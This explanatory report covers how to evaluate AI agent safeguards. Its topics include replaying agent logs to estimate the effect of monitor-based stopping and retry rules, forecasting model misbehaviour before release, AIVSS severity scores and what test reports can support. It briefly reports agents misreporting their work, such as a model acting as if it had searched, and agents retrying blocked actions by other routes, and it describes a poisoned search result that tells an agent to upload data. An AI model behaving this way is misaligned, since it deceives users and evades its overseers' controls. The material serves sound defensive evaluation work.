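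Running a safeguard on the record of an incident gives better evidence than asking whether one could have helped. Anthropic did this with the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which approves or blocks each action before the agent takes it. In the three incidents from the July report, the classifier would have blocked 66, 55 and 7 percent of the model's actions. Anthropic concludes that it would have caught two of the incidents and mostly failed in the third, possibly because that one looked like an ordinary hacking exercise. A replay can't fully predict what an agent would do after a block. In a few reruns, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action in another way, but the classifier blocked those attempts too.

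The office assistant's owner could use the same method to test a rule that requires approval for new recipients. Replaying traces of thefts from past test runs would show how many the rule stops, and replaying ordinary traces would show how often it interrupts legitimate mail.

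## What an agent's logs show about a planned change

Replaying an old trace shows where a new rule would apply, but not always what would happen next. Suppose the office assistant sends every email it writes, and the company wants to hold back the risky ones or switch to a newer model. The company has thousands of traces from ordinary use and wants to know how much of the new risk it can estimate from them. A live trial would expose staff and customers to that risk, while new tests cost money and may not resemble the assistant's real work.

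*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains what an agent's logs can and can't establish about a planned change, and comes with an open Python package for replaying them.

### Sorting the logged runs

In the experiments, a second model, the monitor, scores the risk of each tool call before it runs. An approval rule compares the score with a threshold. A stopping rule ends the run at the first call above the threshold, while a retry rule blocks the call and lets the agent try something else. The logs come from a system that let every call run.

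For each logged run, the package works out what the new rule would have done with the recorded calls and scores. It stops at the first step where the old and new rules differ, because later steps in the log might not have happened under the new rule. Each run then belongs to one of three groups:

- **Unchanged:** the rules agree at every step, so the logged outcome still holds.
- **Stopped:** the new rule ends the run. The company needs to know what harm came before the stop, and has to declare what it assumes happens afterwards.
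- **Continuing differently:** the new rule refuses a call and the agent carries on. The company needs similar cases from the log, reruns from a saved state, or a best and worst case.

The probability of harm under the new rule is the sum of three parts:

P(harm) = P(unchanged and harmful) + P(stopped and harmful) + P(continuing differently and harmful).

The harm rate estimated for a stopping rule can depend heavily on the assumption that a stop causes no further harm. Under that assumption, replaying 1,000 logged runs with the rule predicted harm in 3.9 percent of them, and 1,000 live runs with the same rule gave 3.0 percent. But a user whose assistant stopped halfway might, for example, send the file by hand to the wrong address. The rule stopped 372 of the logged runs before any harm, so if one in ten of those stops later led to harm, the predicted rate would be 7.6 percent.

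### Why the time of harm matters

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a run of four steps, which the monitor scores 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A stopping rule with a threshold of 0.94 allows the first two steps and ends the run before the third.

Suppose the log records that the run caused harm, but not when. The stop would have prevented harm at the fourth step but would have come too late to prevent harm at the second. The log entry is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from it whether the rule would have helped. Collecting more runs with the same gap doesn't solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues prove that, in general, a log is enough to determine the outcomes of the unchanged and stopped runs only if any two runs with identical log entries contribute equally to the sum.

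A stopping rule is harder to assess when the log omits the time of harm. Of the 1,000 logged runs, 39 counted as harmful under the rule when the log included the time. Without it, 94 had to count as harmful, because the harm might have come before the stop. The highest harm rate consistent with the data, at 95 percent confidence, rose from 5.1 to 11.1 percent. A company with a 10 percent limit could therefore approve the rule only if the log included the time of harm.

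The log doesn't always need a separate field for the time of harm. In a simulated airline booking system, a fixed program defined what counted as harm, and running it on the logged tool calls recovered the time of harm in all 1,200 runs. For the office assistant, a timed record of every email sent, with its recipient and attachments, could show when files were leaked.

The four-step log is less useful if the planned change is a retry rule. The agent would then read a refusal after its third call, but the logged fourth step comes from a run with no refusals.

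### Rerunning only the blocked cases

To test retry rules, Zhao and colleagues logged 7,200 runs of an agent using the model Qwen3.5-27B in a sandbox where it could run shell commands. They defined harm as breaking one of four rules, such as a ban on network access. They compared a lenient and a strict retry rule, and would approve one only if they were confident that it kept harm to 25 percent or less and task success to at least 37 percent.

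| | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Logged runs with a blocked call | 1,032 (14%) | 2,929 (41%) |
| Harm, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm, after rerunning blocked cases | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision, from reruns and from live runs | Decline | Approve |

The low end of each range assumes that the agent gives up after a refusal, and the high end assumes that it does harm whenever it has a step left. Both ranges include 25 percent, so the log alone wasn't enough to make either decision.

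During logging, the researchers had saved a copy of the sandbox before every high-scoring call. They restored the copy from just before each run's first blocked call, gave the agent a refusal and let it continue. The strict rule left 4,271 runs unchanged, and 387 of these were harmful. Another 92 runs had their first block at the last step, and 23 of these had already caused harm. The remaining 2,837 runs continued after the refusal, and 730 of them were harmful. The overall rate of harmful runs was (387 + 23 + 730) / 7,200, or 15.8 percent.

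Assuming that a run ends at each refusal avoids reruns, but taking the resulting estimates at face value would have reversed both decisions. Estimated harm under the lenient rule is 24.5 percent, just within the limit. Estimated task success under the strict rule is 33.4 percent, which is too low, because this method counts every blocked run as a failure even though the agent might have finished the task another way.

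The reruns took 31,706 agent calls, half as many as a live test just large enough to reach both decisions at least 90 percent of the time. But producing the log took another 102,779 calls, so the live test would have needed less than half as many calls as the log and reruns combined. A company with logs from ordinary use wouldn't need to make those extra calls, but few companies are likely to have the saved states as well. The experiment produced 16,456 saved states, which took up 441 gigabytes. Zhao and colleagues calculated afterwards that 6,332 of them, or 173 gigabytes, would have been enough to settle the question of harm.

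In all four comparisons, the harm rate was 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points higher in live runs than in reruns. These differences were within the margins set in advance, but a company whose estimate falls just under its limit should allow for them.

Longer tasks make the log less informative about retry rules. In a separate test with up to 40 steps, the share of unchanged runs fell from 77 percent after one step to 57 percent after 40. The range for harm based on the log alone widened to between 4.3 and 47.3 percent.

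Developers can also test a repair on a saved run. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes an open tool that replays most of a recorded failure and reruns chosen steps with new code. In one of its six examples, an email went to too many people, and the test confirms that a list of approved recipients blocks it. The examples use simulated model responses, and each covers a single recorded failure.

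### Changing the model

An old model's logged outcomes are of little use for predicting a new model's behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues repeated 99 logged runs with the same inputs and random seeds, the original model reproduced all of them and a new model reproduced none. Exact agreement is a strict standard, since a new model might word an email differently and be just as safe, but the logged outcome no longer applies once the runs differ.

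The logs still provide realistic starting points for new runs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this at OpenAI. They took logged ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a new model write a new one. A grading model counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the model's release, the researchers compared these predicted rates with the rates in actual use.

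The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates for three GPT-5-series models. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often it would use the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. They were more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, which are the kinds a company most needs to know about. OpenAI says it now uses the method in its safety reviews.

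Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on things outside the conversation. To rerun a request to the office assistant, the company would need the mailbox as it was that morning. Williams and colleagues had saved the code as it was at the time of about 120,000 runs of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. A model imitated the tools, using the saved code, the original trace, past tool results and read-only access to network services. A second model, asked to identify the real run in a pair, chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, which is close to guessing. It did so 11.6 percent of the time when the imitation had none of these resources. Such realism is weaker evidence than a correct forecast of harm.

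This method can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of 1 million conversations is unlikely to include a failure that happens once in 10 million.

### What replay assumes

Replay relies on the assumption that only the rule changes. Other things can change without the company noticing, for example if a provider updates a model but keeps its name. The audit tool in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) therefore records both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reported.

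*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a log contains only the work the old system accepted, and that a new system can change the tasks people submit. If staff find the office assistant's refusals annoying, they might stop giving it urgent mail, and a replay of last year's requests would not show this.

For a replay of an agent's logs to predict the effect of a new rule, the agent must not know about the rule before it is triggered. Zhao and colleagues tested this by announcing a stopping rule in the agent's prompt. The rule stopped 181 of 400 runs when announced and 153 when not, though harm occurred in 10 runs either way. The extra text may have affected the agent for some other reason, but whatever the reason, the replay was wrong about the number of stops. As with evaluation awareness, what a model knows about its situation can change the result.

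The experiments also differ from a real office. They used one family of models in a command-line sandbox and a simulated airline system. The checks on restored states compared only files, so a restored mailbox could match even if an outside service had changed. Harm was also very common in the main experiment, occurring in 34 percent of runs without any rule. If the office assistant leaks a file once in 10,000 runs, a log of 7,200 runs might contain no leaks.

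### What agent systems record

Ng and colleagues looked for checks on finished work in 12 agent systems and harnesses, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot's coding agent. According to public documentation, 11 of the 12 fully record tool outputs, nine record file changes, five record test runs and four keep screenshots. Seven keep full structured logs, and the other five keep partial ones.

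Ng and colleagues didn't check these logs for monitor scores, random seeds, model versions or the time of harm, so their audit doesn't show whether the logs could support a decision about a new rule. The tool records are encouraging because a program may be able to work out the time of harm from them.

The following table shows what the office assistant's owner would need, based mainly on Zhao and colleagues' results.

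| What to keep | Why | When it is unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's score for each call | To find where the old and new rules differ | The monitor gives the same scores when rerun |
| The time of any harm | To tell whether a stop would have come too late | A fixed program can work it out from the tool calls |
| The agent's inputs, random seeds and server settings | To rerun the agent | The new rule only stops runs and uses only logged information |
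| Saved files and mailbox before high-scoring calls | To continue a run after a refusal | The company is considering only stopping rules |

The table leaves out the old rule's automatic decisions because the company can recompute them, but it can't recompute human approvals. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites an email after a policy check blocks it, then gets a person's approval. If the log shows only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rules. *Auditable Agents* also shows that leaving out one required field can make a whole class of rules impossible to check, however many events the log contains. Similarly, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that logs built for debugging may show that an agent sent a message but not which request authorised the recipient.

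Keeping everything would expose private mail to developers and auditors who have no need to see it. To test a stopping rule, the company could delete the text of each email and keep the monitor's scores, the time, whether the recipient was outside the company and whether the attachment was confidential. It could still calculate how many leaks the rule would have prevented, but it couldn't rerun the assistant on those emails to test a retry rule or a new model.

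## Severity scores, reports and the claims they can carry

Suppose an assessor finds that the office assistant sometimes forwards the confidential file. A developer has to fix the fault, and a manager has to decide whether staff can keep using the assistant in the meantime. Neither watched the test, so both depend on what the assessor recorded.

### What a finding should contain

The table shows a full record for the example of twenty attacked runs.

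| Item | Entry for the office assistant |
|---|---|
| System version | Versions of the model, the standing instructions, and the mail and file-search tools |
| Permissions | Reads mail from anyone, searches all files, sends to any address without approval |
| Test case | A stranger's email asks for the file; the run fails if the file or its contents reach an outside address |
| Attack budget | One wording, sent once in each of 20 runs, with no search for better wordings |
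| Trace | All 20 runs, including the 17 without a leak |
| Scorer | A program that checks the simulated outbox |
| Result | 3 leaks and 18 sound summaries in 20 runs |
| Uncertainty | A 95 percent confidence interval of 3 to 38 percent for the leak rate, in a simulated mailbox |

Leaving out an item can lead readers to the wrong conclusion. In *AI Sandboxes* (2026), Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo of Fujitsu Research point out that without a record of the configuration, a change in the surrounding software can look like an improvement in the system under test. For example, if a provider updates the assistant's model in the same week that the company rewrites the instructions, the company might credit the instructions for a drop in leaks. The researchers also warn that a missing attack script can hide how weak the attacker was.

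### From a finding to a blocked release

Developers are more likely to act on a finding if it appears where they already look for bugs. Many tools therefore write their results in SARIF (Static Analysis Results Interchange Format), a standard file format for the output of programs that check code. A result in a SARIF file typically has a rule identifier, a severity level, a message and a location in the code. GitHub, a platform where developers store and review code, can read these files and list the results next to other security warnings.

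The format suits a flaw on a particular line of code better than a leak that happens in three runs out of twenty. A harness can add its own fields for the number of runs and the confidence interval, but a program that doesn't recognise those fields may not display them.

A team can use findings from *AASTF*, an open test suite with more than 130 attack scenarios, to block a release. The documentation includes a script that runs the scenarios on GitHub whenever a developer submits a change. If the team sets the threshold to "high", the program returns 1 if any finding is rated high or critical, 0 if none is, and 2 if the configuration is faulty. Any code other than 0 fails the check, and the team can set GitHub to reject changes that fail. The script uploads the SARIF file whether the check passes or fails.

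The threshold relies on severities that each scenario's author set in advance. In one sample scenario, a poisoned search result contains an instruction to upload data to an attacker's storage. The author rated this critical, and the agent fails if it calls the upload tool at all. The rating would be the same for an agent that handles only public documents as for one that handles payroll.

Chance also affects whether a check passes. If the office assistant leaks the file in 15 percent of runs, it will pass a single-run check 85 percent of the time. A developer who reruns a failed check once raises the chance of a pass to about 98 percent. If the team instead requires 20 clean runs, the chance of a pass falls to about 4 percent.

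A pass also means less if the harness can't observe the agent well. *AASTF* can fully track tool calls only in agents built with LangGraph. Its documentation calls the connections to several other frameworks experimental and their results "indicative, not authoritative". A manager who sees only a pass wouldn't know which kind of connection the test used.

### How AIVSS calculates a severity

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) takes the agent's own abilities into account. Version 0.8 came out in March, as announced in Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). The calculation starts with the flaw's score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used scale from 0 to 10 for software flaws. It then adds an uplift for what the agent can do:

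uplift = (10 − *B*) × (*F* / 10) × *T*

AIVSS = (*B* + uplift) × *M*

*B* is the CVSS score. *F* is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1: autonomy, tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changeable identity, links with other agents, and self-modification. *T* depends on how far attackers have got in exploiting the flaw, and *M* depends on how well existing safeguards work.

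In one of OWASP's worked examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running online assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers. The flaw has a CVSS score of 2.1, which is low. The ten factors add up to 6.5. *T* is 0.97, the value for a flaw with a working demonstration, and *M* is 1 because there is no effective safeguard. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or 4.98. Adding 2.1 gives 7.08, which rounds to 7.1 and falls in the high range of 7.0 to 8.9.

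That rating depends on a debatable half point. OWASP gives the assistant a full point for self-modification because the assistant updates its own goal. But the scoring guide reserves the full point for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or generate and run code. Agents that can change only their own prompts or configuration get half a point, which seems closer to this case. With half a point, the score is 6.7, or medium, and a release check with a threshold of "high" would let the assistant through.

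The table shows which inputs an assessor can check and which require judgement.

| Input | What the assessor can check | What the assessor has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS score (*B*) | Whether the attacker needs a login or network access | How bad the consequences would be |
| Ten factors (*F*) | Settings such as long-term memory and write access | Whether a trait is "partial" or "full" |
| Threat multiplier (*T*): 0.5, 0.97 or 1 | Whether a demonstration or a real attack is on record | Whether a lack of reports means a lack of attacks |
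| Mitigation factor (*M*): 1, 0.83 or 0.67 | How often the safeguard works in tests | Whether that makes it "partial" or "strong" |

The formula has no input for how often an attack succeeds. An assistant that leaks the file in 2 percent of runs could get the same score as one that leaks it in 80 percent, unless the assessor reflects the difference in another input.

The technical flaw also has little effect on the score. For an agent with the factors in the example and no effective safeguard, the formula reduces to about 6.3 + 0.37*B*, so even a flaw with a CVSS score of zero would get 6.3. OWASP treats a large uplift as a sign that the agent's deployment contributes more to the risk than the flaw does, and recommends restricting the agent in such cases. That may be good advice, but the uplift isn't evidence for it, because the formula gives a large uplift to any minor flaw in an agent like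 this.

Safeguards can have an even larger effect. A "strong" mitigation multiplies the score by 0.67, so even the worst possible flaw scores 6.7, below the high range. A check that blocks high findings would therefore never block a flaw whose safeguards the assessor had judged strong. OWASP reserves this rating for safeguards that someone has validated under real operating conditions. It says the designers agreed on 0.67 as a provisional value and plan to adjust it as users report results.

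OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent, because the steps on the scale aren't equal. But it considers the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 meaningful, because the rating changes from medium to high. The example above shows that a small change can be enough to cross that line. OWASP also recommends that a committee of security, privacy and engineering staff classify each agent before release, using both the scores and their own judgement. Unlike an automatic check, the committee could question the half point in the example.

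### What a letter grade leaves out

RiskRubric is a public rating of AI models led by the Cloud Security Alliance. It scores each model from 0 to 100 in areas such as security, privacy and reliability, then combines the scores into a grade from A to F.

Suppose a scheme of this kind runs 100 scenarios and gives a B to any model that passes 80 to 89 of them. Two models each fail 15, but the first model's failures are spread over many subjects, while the second's all involve sending private files to strangers. Both get a B, although the second is a much worse choice for the office assistant.

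The grade also doesn't show the uncertainty. If the scenarios are a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for 85 passes out of 100 runs from about 76 to 91 percent, or from a C to an A. A reader can't recover the failed scenarios, the number of attempts or the interval from the letter alone. A model's grade also doesn't cover the tools and permissions the company adds.

### Why a mapped test does not show compliance

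Crosswalks are tables that link test results to laws and standards. OWASP published AIVSS 0.8 with a crosswalk to AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. A company can use a crosswalk to find which requirements its tests relate to and which have no test. A match shows that a test and a requirement concern the same subject, but the requirement often covers much more than the test.

*AASTF* goes too far in labeling a run with no high or critical findings "compliant" with the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The stated rule sets no minimum number of scenarios, so a run limited to one category of threat could apparently earn the label. An agent that refuses every request could apparently earn it too.

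A critical finding leads to the label "non-compliant" under Article 9, which the documentation associates with behavioural risk. But Article 9 requires the provider to set up, document and maintain a system for managing risks throughout the product's life, and test runs in which the agent is attacked cannot show whether that system exists. The article also applies only to AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, and an ordinary office assistant may not be one.

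Singh and colleagues distinguish evidence about a procedure from evidence about a system's behaviour. For example, they list an AI policy, internal audits and management reviews among the records expected under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI in an organisation. The office assistant could pass every security test while the company had none of these records, and a company could have them all without ever testing whether the assistant leaks files.

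High-risk systems under the AI Act undergo a conformity assessment. A provider that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to conform, but only with the requirements that the standard covers. A crosswalk written by the makers of a test suite has no such legal effect. The forwarded-file test could still contribute to a company's evidence on cybersecurity if the report made clear what the test covered.

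### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose the assistant goes through 629 attacked cases without a leak. If the cases are independent and the true leak rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)⁶²⁹. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent. For *n* clean cases, it is

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 629 cases this gives 0.48 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer. (A two-sided interval, the kind used for the smaller tests earlier, extends slightly further, to 0.58 percent.)

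A rate of 0.48 percent would still mean an average of 48 leaks per 10,000 hostile emails. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 test cases with no leaks.

The calculation treats the cases as independent, but the 629 cases in the original AgentDojo share only 27 attacker goals. If the goal alone determined whether an attack worked, there would effectively be 27 independent cases, and the bound would be about 10.5 percent. The user's task and the placement of the attack also have some effect, so the appropriate bound probably lies between 0.48 and 10.5 percent.

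Even 629 independent cases support a bound only for attacks drawn from the same pool. GPT-5.4, for example, withstood AgentDojo's published attack wording, but many of the attacks Chen and colleagues developed by search succeeded against it. The bound is also invalid if developers fixed the assistant after each failure and reran the same cases until all passed.

Nor does the bound cover leaks that the scorer can't detect, such as files sent in calendar invitations when it checks only the outbox.

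### From sandboxed tools to real accounts

The company wants to use such results to decide whether the assistant can have access to real accounts. Singh and colleagues propose that assessors separate test results from conclusions about deployment. A test result should name the environment, the cases and how the outcome was measured, as in "the assistant leaked no files in 629 cases with a simulated mailbox". A conclusion about deployment might be "the assistant is safe to use with staff's real mail accounts". Drawing that conclusion from the test result requires assumptions, for example that the simulation is realistic and that the cases cover the important attacks.

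The assessor lists the kinds of evidence without which the second claim would fail, choosing from 15 dimensions such as reproducibility, containment and realism of the network. Each gets a grade of strong, moderate, weak or absent. Unclear evidence counts as absent. The claim can then be no stronger than the lowest grade:

strength of claim ≤ minimum grade of the necessary evidence.

Singh and colleagues apply the rule to agents that did well in WebArena, which provides copies of web applications, and ToolSandbox, which provides simulated tools. The table adapts their example to the office assistant.

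| Necessary evidence | What the company has | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Complete traces and a record of every simulated email | Strong |
| Reproducibility | Saved versions, settings and test cases | Strong |
| Resistance to attack | Many cases, but only one published wording | Weak |
| Transfer to real use | No comparison with real mail software | Weak |
| Containment of real accounts | No test of what the real login would let the assistant do | Absent |

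The lowest grade is "absent", so the company has no support for the claim that real accounts are safe. This doesn't mean they are unsafe. The company can still claim that, with the simulated tools, the assistant completed its tasks and leaked no files.

Another 10,000 runs in the simulated mailbox would not change the result, because none of them would test the real login. The company could create a real account with no private mail and try to open other people's mailboxes, write to forbidden addresses and revoke the assistant's access during a task. If the controls worked each time and the company kept the records, containment might rise to strong. The overall claim would then rise only to weak, and it could go no higher until the evidence about both attacks and transfer improved.

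The company could also change the claim by adding a safeguard. If the real mail server rejects every outside address, the claim that the assistant can't email the file to an outsider depends only on the server's rule and whether the assistant can alter that rule. Singh and colleagues insist that such a safeguard needs its own evidence and mustn't share the weakness it is meant to cover. For example, a second model that reads the same hostile email could fail for the same reason as the first.

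The rule prevents plentiful easy evidence from making up for missing evidence, but it depends heavily on judgement. Two assessors could choose different dimensions or grade the same test differently. Singh and colleagues require a written reason for each choice and forbid leaving out a dimension because its grade is inconvenient. Taking the minimum also discards information, since a claim with one weak support gets the same grade as a claim with five weak ones. The grade isn't a probability of safety, and even strong grades on every dimension don't prove that the evidence as a whole is sufficient.

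### Proposed minimum standards for reports

Li, Fung and colleagues propose eight items that every new benchmark for agent safety should report. Singh and colleagues say reviewers need records of six things to trace a claim back to the experiment: the scenarios, the platform, the execution, the true outcomes, the attacks or faults, and the approvals. The table compares the two lists.

| Item | Li, Fung and colleagues | Singh and colleagues |
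|---|---|---|
| Attacker and access | Threat model and the agent's authority | Attack or fault behind each deviation |
| Test environment | Category, from synthetic to live | Detailed configuration |
| Software versions | Not listed | Yes |
| Traces | Not listed | Yes |
| Usefulness | Combined score with safety, and needless refusals | Not listed |
| Severity of harm | Yes | Not listed |
| Uncertainty | Variation between runs, with 95 percent intervals | Results for each scenario and sampling records |
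| Accuracy of the scorer | Audit of any model used as a judge | Records of the true outcomes |
| Link to general ability | Correlation with capability benchmarks | Not listed |
| Approval and scope of the claim | Not listed | Yes |

The first list helps people compare models and notice when one scores well only because it does little. The second helps a reviewer check a particular test before a system goes into use. The office assistant's owner needs both lists, plus the attack budget, which is not a separate item in either.

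Many published benchmarks leave out basic information. Li, Fung and colleagues found that 26 of the 45 works in their survey, which included five related tools and datasets, lacked a count of tasks or of tools. Their comparison of 12 models gives confidence intervals but no measure of usefulness. Outsiders can recompute the rankings from the released scores and analysis code, but they can't read the runs because the release omits about 700 megabytes of original logs.
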